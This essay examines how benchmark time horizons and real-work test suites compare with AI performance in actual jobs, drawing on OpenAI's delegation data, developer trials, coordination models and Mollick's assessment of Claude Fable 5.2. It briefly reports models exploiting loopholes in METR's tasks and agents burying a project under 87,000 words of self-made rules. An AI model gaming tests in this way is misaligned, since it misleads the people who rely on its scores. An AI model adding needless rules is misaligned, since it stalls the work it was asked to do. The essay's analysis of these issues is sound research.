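In January 2026, Cotra forecast the year's best time horizon, giving a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The percentiles let readers judge later whether she had been unlucky or overconfident. She was forecasting a test result, but a forecast of performance in use needs the same detail.

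Suppose a company is considering a system with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours. With the slope used in the earlier worked example, the system should complete 77% of tasks that take people four hours. The company draws 200 such tasks from its queue and assigns 100 to the system and 100 to its staff. The system completes 55 alone and another 20 with help, while the staff complete 92. The 95% interval for the system's unassisted rate runs from about 45% to 65%, so the forecast was too high. The staff also failed a few tasks, but adjusting for this by dividing 55 by 92 raises the system's rate only to 60%.

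Random assignment matters because people choose what to delegate. Suppose a system completes 75% of routine tasks and 35% of unusual ones. It would complete 55% of a queue split evenly between the two. Staff who know its weaknesses might instead give it 80 routine tasks and 20 unusual ones, which would raise its success rate to 67%. That figure fairly describes how useful the system is to those staff, but it overstates how much of the whole queue the system could complete.

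Testers can easily miss human help, since a colleague who corrects the system halfway through may not think of this as help. Staff may also learn to split a large assignment into small requests, which raises the success rate even if the assignment takes as long as before. The tester can guard against this by counting assignments as the client or manager originally stated them. The tester can also keep an older version of the system running on a random share of the work. If the older version's success rate rises too, people have probably changed how they use the system.

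A benchmark can rank systems correctly even when it predicts their level of performance badly. A company choosing between five systems needs only a correct ranking, which it can check by giving all five the same sample of tasks. Someone forecasting how many people a system could replace also needs an accurate prediction of how well it will perform.

### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to agents

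OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, contains some of the most detailed data on work inside an AI company. It covers tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegated to AI agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents working without human intervention in October completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%.

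An earlier report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), explains how the company measured success. An agentic classifier, an AI system that sorts records of agents' work, judged whether each task had succeeded. The company measured difficulty by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and did not plot points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

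If the November figures come from the same method, they have two weaknesses. The classifier may label plausible but wrong results as correct, as other model judges do. Leaving out uncertain outcomes could also make the success rate too high or too low. Suppose the classifier labeled 300 of 1,000 tasks uncertain and 46% of the other 700 successful. The success rate for all 1,000 would be 32% if every uncertain task had failed and 62% if every one had succeeded.

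The unassisted rate also understates what researchers get done with agents. In the six months before the September report, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If that was still true in October, and agents completed 35% of such tasks alone, then agents and people together completed more than 70%. Also, when a researcher stops an agent after ten minutes to correct it, no one can tell whether it would have recovered by itself.

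Success varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model), according to Udinmwen (2026) in TechRadar. The average success rate therefore depends heavily on which tasks researchers delegate. If these were the only two kinds of task and agents got no better at either, raising the share of training-run checks from 10% to 40% would raise the average from 30% to 47%.

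The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks did change, so better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the improvement. The September report found that the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs had grown notably since January. OpenAI could separate the two explanations by publishing success rates for each kind of task in each month, then recalculating October's average with March's mix of tasks.

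The September report also includes evidence that doesn't depend on the classifier. Researchers posted fewer requests in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical help, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had taken over the traffic. Fewer people came to several teams' office hours for help with experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This suggests that agents were solving problems that people used to bring to colleagues, although it doesn't measure what share of attempts succeeded.

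### Naam's comparison with projected horizons

Naam measures how far benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work. He converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the time horizons expected on METR's tests, then compares these with time horizons in use, which come from OpenAI's report and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

At 80% success, Naam's projected horizons for the companies' own models are 33 times as long as the horizon in use at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. The original AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of very rapid AI progress, gives ratios of 111 and 114. For the leading models of 1 September, Naam projects 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply horizons in use of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If the ratios of 33 and 41 are based on the same horizons in use,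 Naam's projections for the companies' own models were between six and seven hours.

Naam attributes the gap to benchmark builders preferring clear-cut tasks that a program can mark. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, whose tasks are easier and more verifiable. Newsroom America notes that people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

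A rough calculation from OpenAI's success rates supports the low 80% figure. The last two rows of the table come from fitting METR's type of curve to the two rates for each month, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
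| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 80% figures are extrapolations to tasks far shorter than any in the two groups, so they are much less certain than the 50% figures. Still, the October estimate of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12.

Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections did. The table suggests that this happened because agents improved so much on long tasks that the curve flattened, which held down the 80% horizon. The 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling roughly every five months. Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of about 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. If both rates continued, the gap would nearly double every year, as Naam's argument suggests, but performance in use would also improve quickly.

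### How much of the gap is real

One of the three objections Naam lists to his comparison is that the Epoch index may be a poor basis for projecting horizons, because it combines many benchmarks while METR's tasks cover only a few kinds of work. METR's direct measurements offer a check. Kinniment and colleagues report 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks. With a slope of 0.6, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 5.4 hours. That is 27 times the 12 minutes at OpenAI, so using the measurement instead of the index only narrows the gap from 33-fold to 27-fold. The objection does more damage to the ratios of 133 and 177. If 26.7 hours is meant as an 80% horizon, it is about five times the 5.4 hours derived from the measurement.

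Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. Anthropic has not published comparable data. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic's own index showed that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the index relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so it can't be converted into a horizon. However, Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models get similar scores on the Epoch index, so Anthropic's models alone probably would not close a gap this large. OpenAI's and Google's horizons are also close to each other, so the gap is probably not specific to one company, unless both companies' measurements have the same bias.

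The most serious objection concerns impossible tasks. Some requests at work are impossible to complete, for example because the necessary data no longer exist. A benchmark contains few such tasks because its builders look for and remove them. METR (2026) changed or removed tasks in its suite when a description was confusing, a model could easily exploit a loophole, or the scoring had errors.

Impossible tasks have a large effect on an 80% horizon. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible, whatever their length. To succeed on 80% of all requests, a system has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones (0.80 / 0.85). On a curve with a slope of 0.6, the 94% horizon is only a fifth as long as the 80% horizon. A 33-fold gap would then shrink to less than sevenfold if the same system were measured only on possible tasks. The 50% horizon would change much less, by a factor of 1.5. If 20% of requests were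 impossible, a system that failed any of the possible ones would never reach 80%.

Nobody outside the companies knows what share of the requests are impossible, and not every badly specified request should count as impossible. A good employee handles a confusing request by asking a question or finding the missing file, and an agent that can't do so has failed at a real part of the work. OpenAI could estimate the share by giving a random sample of the same requests to researchers who had not seen them and publishing the percentage they complete.

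The human times differ as well. METR's contractors are new to the code, while an estimate for an OpenAI researcher may assume the researcher already knows it. If this makes METR's times three times as long, a 33-fold gap shrinks to 11-fold. ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error of similar size, a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Random errors in the estimated times would also flatten the curve and shorten the 80% horizon.

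Delegation probably has the opposite effect, because researchers have little reason to give agents tasks they expect them to fail. Success on a random sample of the researchers' work would likely be lower than 46%, which would make the gap between the test and the whole job larger than in Naam's figures.

The gap at 50% success is a better guide, because it needs less extrapolation and impossible tasks distort it less. METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's October data. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's researchers may have used weaker models for some tasks, and differences in timing could account for a factor of two or three. Even so, a large shortfall remains. A company that plans to delegate day-long tasks because of a model's benchmark horizon should expect many more failures than the curve predicts. However, Naam's factors of 33 to 41 are too uncertain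 to use as a general correction.

### Trials of developers working with AI

Success on a task doesn't necessarily save anyone time. The company's 100 four-hour tasks would take its staff 400 hours. The system completes 55 alone, 20 need an hour of help each, and staff have to redo the other 25. If writing instructions and checking the result take half an hour per task, people spend 170 hours in total. The total rises to 320 hours if these take two hours per task, and to 470 if they take three and a half, which is more time than the staff would need without the system.

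A randomised trial can measure performance in use directly. Researchers randomly decide whether a developer may use AI on each task, then compare how long the tasks take. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, a summary of METR's research, reports that experienced open-source developers in METR's 2025 trial took 19% longer when they could use AI. The result is now of historical interest because it concerned models from early 2025, but it still illustrates the gap between completing tasks and being useful in a job. Models at the time could already complete many software tasks by themselves.

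METR ran a follow-up study with newer models. Its *Progress Report* (February 2026) concludes that recent models do speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part because they expected AI to speed up their work. Others took part but withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR therefore thinks the true gain was probably larger than the raw data suggested.

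Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the other six. A trial of all ten would show a saving of four hours out of 20, or 20%. If the developer withholds the four tasks on which AI helps, the trial will show no saving.

Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes the time per task misleading. A developer who does three two-hour tasks one after another needs six hours. With three agents working at the same time, each task might take three hours, but all three would be done after three hours. Timing each task would show a 50% slowdown, although the developer had doubled their output.

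Some of these problems have practical solutions. A trial can assign whole weeks to working with or without AI and count the finished work, a method that still works when people run several agents at once. Employers can supply the tasks so that developers can't withhold them. Recruiting people to work for weeks without tools they now rely on is harder, and those who agree may be the ones who benefit least from the tools. METR has explored estimating time savings from transcripts of coding agents' work. This avoids the recruitment problem but requires guessing how long the work would have taken without the agent.

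### From completed tasks to faster research

AI companies also publish figures on how much their researchers use agents. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, an elevenfold increase, and the median researcher's usage would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices. Agents may run for a long time because they are doing a lot of useful work or because they are repeating failed attempts.

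OpenAI's September report gives a reason to expect research as a whole to speed up less than its individual activities. As agents take over the tasks that are easiest to automate, the remaining tasks take up more of researchers' time and limit how much the whole process speeds up. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. In interviews for the November report, researchers criticised the agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop".

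Checking results can also become a bottleneck. On 6 October OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts after finding that a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised 14 others. An agent that produces ten times as many results requires up to ten times as much checking, unless the results come with proofs that a computer can verify.

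Evidence is mixed on whether AI is speeding up research overall. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for that model, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI is automating some components with people still involved. METR's November assessment of Anthropic found that the company's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration.

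These findings can both be right because they cover different companies and use different measures. METR's assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The assessment also measured research output by benchmark improvement. If part of that improvement doesn't carry over to work outside the tests, useful progress accelerated less than benchmark progress did.

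### From more code to more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, according to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article on the study.

The difference between a 180% rise in activity and a 30% rise in releases is about what one would expect if coding were only part of making a release. If the rise in activity means that coding is 2.8 times as fast, and coding originally took 36% of the work, then the same release now needs 13% for coding and 64% for everything else, such as design, testing and approval. That is 77% of the original work, so the same team can make 30% more releases. This is a simple illustration, not the study's explanation. The 180% figure was also the largest effect, and more activity doesn't always mean faster progress, since AI may produce longer code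 for the same feature.

Releases rose much less than coding activity, which is evidence about the gap between task and job. Downloads are more informative about the gap between job and economic output. More releases don't give people more hours to use software, and many of the additional releases may be minor updates or products with little demand. Downloads are still an imperfect measure of economic value, because they would miss an internal program that a company wrote with AI, even if it saved the company millions.

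None of these results shows that the coding benchmarks were wrong. A benchmark of software repairs might perfectly predict how many repairs a model completes at work without predicting how many people will download the repaired program. A rise in releases would also be weak evidence that the benchmark was valid, because companies might have hired more programmers or relaxed their standards at the same time.

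Economic effects also lag behind scores. A company has to learn what a new model can do, give it access to its files and reorganise the work people do before and after it. Researchers then need months of data to detect a change in output, and by then the model is out of date. If horizons in use kept doubling every five months, they would become about 28 times longer during a two-year study. An average over those two years would be a poor guide to the effects of the models on sale at the end.

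Researchers can distinguish a lag from a lasting gap by following companies that adopted the same system at different times and comparing them 6, 12 and 24 months after adoption. If output rises steadily after adoption, the companies were probably still learning how to use the system. If it stays flat even in companies that have reorganised their work, something other than the model's ability at individual tasks is limiting output. The researchers would need to compare companies of similar size and record when each changed models, because later adopters usually start with a better system.

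## What a real-work suite cannot establish about AGI

Results on a suite of paid work are not enough on their own to conclude that a system is generally capable if it passes, or that it isn't if it fails. People tend to draw both conclusions, but each needs its own argument.

Real work still has strong advantages as a criterion. Developers can dismiss a failure on a grid puzzle by saying that nobody needs the puzzle solved, but they can't dismiss a failure on a tax return that way. Governments and workers also want to know how AI will affect jobs, which they can't learn from puzzle scores. Work tests abilities that nobody has thought to list, because a client can reject a floor plan without knowing which ability the architect lacked. A developer who trains a model for a test of real work at least ends up with a useful product.

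### From passing the suite to being general

As with Nilsson's employment test, a company could pass a suite of 44 occupations with 44 specialised models. OpenAI's Charter arguably allows this, since it refers to "systems" in the plural. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model, so a collection of models should not fail merely because it is a collection. A better check is to test it on tasks withheld from its makers, as in the household robot test. If it averages 80% on the 44 occupations but 25% on ten new ones, even with the training material a new employee would get, it has only a large set of narrow skills.

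Even a broad suite leaves out most work, and the 29 benchmarks in Mercor's survey cover only about 5% of listed tasks. Even a random sample of all tasks would contain few emergencies, though hospitals pay anaesthetists partly to handle them. If an emergency comes up once in 1,000 tasks, a random sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including one. Testers can add emergencies deliberately and report those results separately.

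A list of tasks also leaves out the parts of a job that nobody assigns. Every task in a suite begins with an instruction, so somebody has already noticed that it needs doing. An accountant filing invoices may notice that a supplier's bank details changed a week before a large payment and phone the supplier. Testers can plant such problems in the files without mentioning them, then count how many the system reports and how many false alarms it raises.

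A real-work suite also misses learning on the job, for a similar reason. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* describes a support specialist at a software company, who has to keep up with new features and bugs and decide when to ask for help, from whom, and with what. A suite of separate support requests would miss most of this, because nothing carries over from one request to the next. A month of requests in order, with the software changing in the second week, would test this learning.

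People can also be held responsible for their mistakes. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) describes an AI system that ran a San Francisco shop, fell behind on the rent, approved leave too readily and lost $62,000 in four months. People bore the consequences. Liability is a legal status, not an ability, so a system that nobody can sue could still be an AGI. But it may be unable to fill a job even if it passes every task in the job description. Testers can measure whether a system finds, reports and corrects its own errors, which is a related ability.

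Finally, what counts as "most" work changes as work reorganises around AI. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) cites studies of freelance platforms where the number of jobs fell after AI tools arrived and the remaining listings shifted towards complex work. For example, a platform might have 60 simple jobs and 40 complex ones, and a system might complete 90% of the simple jobs and 20% of the complex ones, or 62% overall. If clients then stop posting 50 of the simple jobs because they use the system directly, the same system completes only 34% of the jobs that remain. A system could keep falling short of "most" work because the jobs it has taken over are no longer counted. Statistical offices have a similar problem when they measure inflation, because people change what they buy. Testers could publish one score for the work of a fixed year and another for current work.

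### From failing the suite to lacking generality

A system can fail a task for reasons that have little to do with its ability. The tester can often identify the reason by removing a suspected obstacle and running the task again.

| Possible reason | Example | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Missing access | the system can't open the client's accounts | supply a copy of the same records |
| No body | the task requires a site survey | a person takes whatever measurements the system requests |
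| No legal permission | only a licensed lawyer may sign the filing | lawyers grade the unsigned draft |
| Cost | the run stops at its spending limit | raise the limit and report both results |
| House style | graders reject an unfamiliar layout | provide a style guide and five past examples |

Institutions impose delays that retesting cannot remove. Mollick (2025), in *The Shape of AI*, points to clinical trials and drug approval, which take time however capable the AI is. A system that designed a good drug in an afternoon would still fail a test that required an approved drug within a year.

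Other failures persist after the tester has helped, and these reveal a real weakness. A good employee picks up house style from a few examples, so a system that still gets it wrong after seeing them has learned poorly. A new personal assistant may be of little use until they know their employer's preferences, so a system that does well once someone writes those preferences down only lacked information. But a system has failed to learn if it still doesn't know them after a month of working with the same person.

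Some people argue that current models already have the raw intelligence for AGI and need only the right scaffold. In his early 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd replies that some of the gaps look like gaps in skill, and that if nobody has built the scaffold, we don't yet have AGI. His reply is right as an answer to claims that AGI has arrived, but a safety researcher may also need to know what a model could do if someone built a better scaffold next month.

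Nearly everyone would fail most of a real-work suite, as MIRI conceded about its vocational exams, but nobody would conclude that an accountant lacked general intelligence because she failed a paralegal's tasks. Todd defends comparing AI with specialists because employers hire specialists, not people chosen at random, and that comparison is right for deciding whether AI could replace a workforce. But the accountant's generality lies partly in her ability to retrain as a paralegal. A test of generality should therefore apply Chollet's idea of learning efficiency to occupations, measuring how efficiently a system learns a new one compared with a person changing careers. Failing at first counts more against the system than against the accountant, because the system's training data probably included textbooks for many of the 44 occupations.

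### Measuring generality without a theory of intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar and colleagues propose that testers stop looking for an abstract intelligence behind the scores and measure generality directly. They define it as expected performance over a "task environment":

E_G(M) = the average of f_M(t) over tasks t drawn from Q

Here f_M(t) is the performance of model M on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q gives the probability of each task coming up. They think testers don't need two common assumptions, stability (that a fixed set of tasks will keep representing ability) and realism (that an inner property called intelligence produces the scores).

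They illustrate this with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first aims for good average performance across all the sports and gets a robot that can play them all. The second tests only on handball and badminton and gets a robot that fails at polo. The third assumes a hidden "athletic intelligence" and can't find any set of numbers that captures what all three sports need. This last claim is too strong, because three numbers, one for skill at each sport, would do. The example shows that an engineer can pursue generality without assuming a hidden quantity, but it doesn't show that no such quantity exists.

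Dhar and colleagues also use learning theory to argue for testing on many tasks. In their analysis, testing on n tasks shrinks a bound on the error in predicting future performance by a factor of about √n, so with 100 tasks the bound would be about a tenth as large as with one task. The guarantee covers only new tasks from the same environment, so a guarantee based on office tasks doesn't extend to nursing.

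An average can't distinguish a model that fails only the hardest tasks from one that fails only trivial ones, so one proposal adds a measure of generality, the reciprocal of the spread of the curve of success against difficulty. A narrower spread gives a higher score. Used alone, this measure can mislead. Under this formula, a model that completes every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder gets 3.5, while a model that completes every task up to difficulty 10 gets only 0.11, although it can do everything the weaker model can and much more. Testers would do better to publish the whole curve.

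The proposal supports regularly drawing fresh tasks for real-work suites from a stated range of work and treating the score as an estimate of performance across that range. Testers still have to choose Q, which is as open to dispute as choosing weights for occupations.

### Coordination between agents

Most benchmarks test one system at a time, but organisations do much of the world's paid work. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, an essay for Google's DeepMind Institute, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that tests of single systems therefore miss the thresholds at which AI would transform the economy.

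They distinguish competence, which is skill at tasks such as coding, from coordination, the ability to work with others. Competence affects how much each member of a team produces. Coordination affects how large the team can grow before additional members reduce output per person. The worked example in their formal paper uses this equation:

output per member = L × e^(1.75m / (1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

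- m is the number of members.
- L is the team's competence, the harmonic mean of its average coding and writing skills. A weakness in either skill holds the team back.
- c is the members' average coordination.

The middle factor is the gain from dividing the work, which levels off as the team grows. The last factor is the effort of keeping up with more colleagues, which keeps growing as long as c is below 1.

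The coder in the example scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and the writer's scores are reversed. The human rows below come from the paper. The AI rows apply the same equation to an invented agent that scores 3 for both skills.

| Team | Competence | Coordination | Best size | Output per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coders only | 1.8 | 0.75 | 6 | 5.0 |
| Equal numbers of coders and writers | 5 | 0.75 | 6 | 13.8 |
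| AI copies | 3 | 0.75 | 6 | 8.3 |
| AI copies that coordinate better | 3 | 0.95 | 34 | 13.7 |

No person in the example has a competence above 1.8 alone, so the AI agent would beat any of them on a test that required both skills. The mixed human team still produces about two thirds more per member than the team of AI copies with the same coordination, because its members make up for one another's weaknesses while the copies all have the same ones. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence". Raising the AI's coordination to 0.95 closes almost all of the gap without changing either skill, so scores on a coding and writing benchmark would not improve. If coordination rises above 1, output per copy keeps rising with the size of the team, and in a large enough market a single AI firm takes over almost all production.

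Individual tests can also undervalue people. The example includes two coordinators who score 1 for both skills but 0.97 for coordination. Each would produce about 2.3 units alone, but adding both to the twelve specialists raises total output from 165 to 182, which is more than 8 units per coordinator.

The paper's definition of "minimal AGI" requires a system to match only the average person's individual competence and coordination. In the paper's example, all 14 people keep their jobs when such a system arrives, although the specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90. Steady employment would therefore be poor evidence that minimal AGI had not arrived.

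The evidence behind the model is not yet settled. Imas and colleagues cite an estimate that the output of AI teams grows as team size to the power of 0.48 to 0.68, so ten times as many agents produce about three to five times as much. They note that the estimate leaves out the value of finishing sooner. 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026) reports that the researchers also tested 100 people in six subjects. Scores in one subject hardly predicted scores in another, and pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs. Psychologists have found for more than a century that such scores correlate, so the result needs replication in a larger group.

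To measure coordination, Imas and colleagues propose recording how output changes with the number of identical copies when each copy gets the same amount of computing. For example, a tester could ask teams of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 copies to build and document a large program in a day, then count the working features. If one copy finishes 10 features and 16 copies finish 53, output has grown as team size to the power of 0.6. Such a test has several requirements:

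- The parts of the project must depend on one another. Copies could solve 128 unrelated problems without coordinating at all.
- The measure of output should have no maximum. A percentage score would level off near 100% even if coordination were perfect.
- A single copy should also attempt the project with the whole team's computing budget, to show whether one agent working longer would do better.
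- The largest teams must be large enough. In the equation above, with coordination at 0.75, output grows as team size to the power of about 1.17 between one member and six. A tester who stopped there would wrongly conclude that coordination had passed 1. Between 64 and 128 members, the power is 0.77.

The rules for working together also affect the result. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes agents that bid for the chance to act and earn or lose virtual money based on what they contribute. The work supports the idea that better rules can make a group more capable without stronger models, so evaluators should report the rules as well as the model with any coordination score.

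Imas and colleagues present their scenarios as results of a theoretical model, not forecasts. The human advantage in the example also depends on every AI worker being a copy of the same model. A company could get some of the benefit of a mixed human team by combining models from different developers or training copies for different roles.

### Is Claude Fable 5.2 almost AGI?

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November 2026 and judged it "almost" AGI. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer. He explicitly excludes physical work, dealing with people and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. Fable 5.2 could therefore be almost AGI by his definition and still fall well short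 of the Charter's.

Mollick based his judgement on a varied set of projects. Fable 5.2 turned a small USB keyboard into a game console with six games on its first try, although he could find no public instructions for this. He also asked it to launch a business that would earn $20,000 in a year and take at most 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas, chose a service that would alert equipment sellers to planned park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan. He stopped before the launch, however, so nobody knows whether Fable 5.2 could have run the business.

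The weaknesses Mollick found were mostly in taste and judgement. He asked Fable 5.2 for an enjoyable version of a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick and other AI systems found no major factual errors, but the first version was dull and the next was a childish game. Fable 5.2 noticed neither problem itself, though it fixed each within minutes once he pointed it out. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) adds that agents assigned to check its projects found errors but did not assess overall length, repetition or appeal, so Mollick had to do that himself.

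A larger project tested how agents work together. According to 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), Fable 5.2 and a group of agents built 328 virtual 3D worlds in two days. Mollick then told them to stop building and polish what they had. The agents created a bureaucracy with 87,000 words of rules, and the number of new worlds fell from hundreds a day to about ten. Mollick had asked them to stop building, so the drop alone doesn't show poor coordination. The rules are better evidence of it, but they come from a single project.

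These projects show that Fable 5.2 can do impressive work in several fields. They are weaker evidence that it matches most experts at most tasks, because Mollick chose the projects himself and made no blind comparison with experts' work. Two of his comparisons were also with students, not with the "most human experts" in his definition. He found the business plan impressive by the standards of an MBA class, and 新智元 reports that a research paper exceeded what he expects of a second-year doctoral student. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a short commentary on the post, Downes (2026) found the demonstration convincing but could not afford to repeat the tests.

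Other assessments use different standards and often different models.

| Source | Standard | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mollick | most experts, at most intellectual tasks on a computer | his own projects with Fable 5.2 | "almost" AGI |
| Hong | what Epoch AI expects of its employees | six recent models, including Fable 5.2, on Epoch's own tasks | no model met the standard on any task |
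| Todd | skilled people, across most cognitive tasks | models from early 2026 | not yet AGI |

Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, called GPT-6 Astra "proto-AGI". Greg Brockman had suggested that people may look back on Astra as the start of an era, which Bauschard distinguished from a claim that OpenAI had measured AGI and Astra had passed. 虎嗅网 argues that the continuing dispute shows AGI has not arrived, but people with incompatible definitions of AGI could disagree about any system, however capable.

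Hong and Mollick may both be right about what they observed. Epoch's tests measured whether a model could finish work to a required standard without human help, while Mollick gave feedback on some projects and counted the improved results. But Epoch's tasks come from one research organisation and cover a small part of the intellectual work in his definition. Todd wrote before Fable 5.2 existed, so his examples of what AI can't do may be out of date. His requirement that an AGI learn from experience still applies, and Mollick's projects hardly tested it.

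The label "jagged AGI" doesn't show how much progress AI has made, because Mollick had already applied it in April 2025 to o3 and Gemini 2.5, which were much weaker models (quoted in Willison, 2025). He meant that they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough that users often needed expertise to know where to trust them.

A tester could check Mollick's current claim by drawing 200 computer-based intellectual tasks at random from many professions and having specialists compare Fable 5.2's work blind with a typical expert's. If Fable 5.2 matched or beat the expert on 120 tasks, its rate would be 60%, with a 95% interval of about 53% to 67%. That would meet the literal definition, which requires only "most" tasks, even if Fable 5.2 did terribly on the other 80. However, the weaknesses Mollick describes often affect one part of a task that Fable 5.2 otherwise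 does well. The outcome would therefore depend on whether the specialists rejected a whole piece of work for one serious lapse in judgement, so the tester would have to settle that rule before the comparison began.
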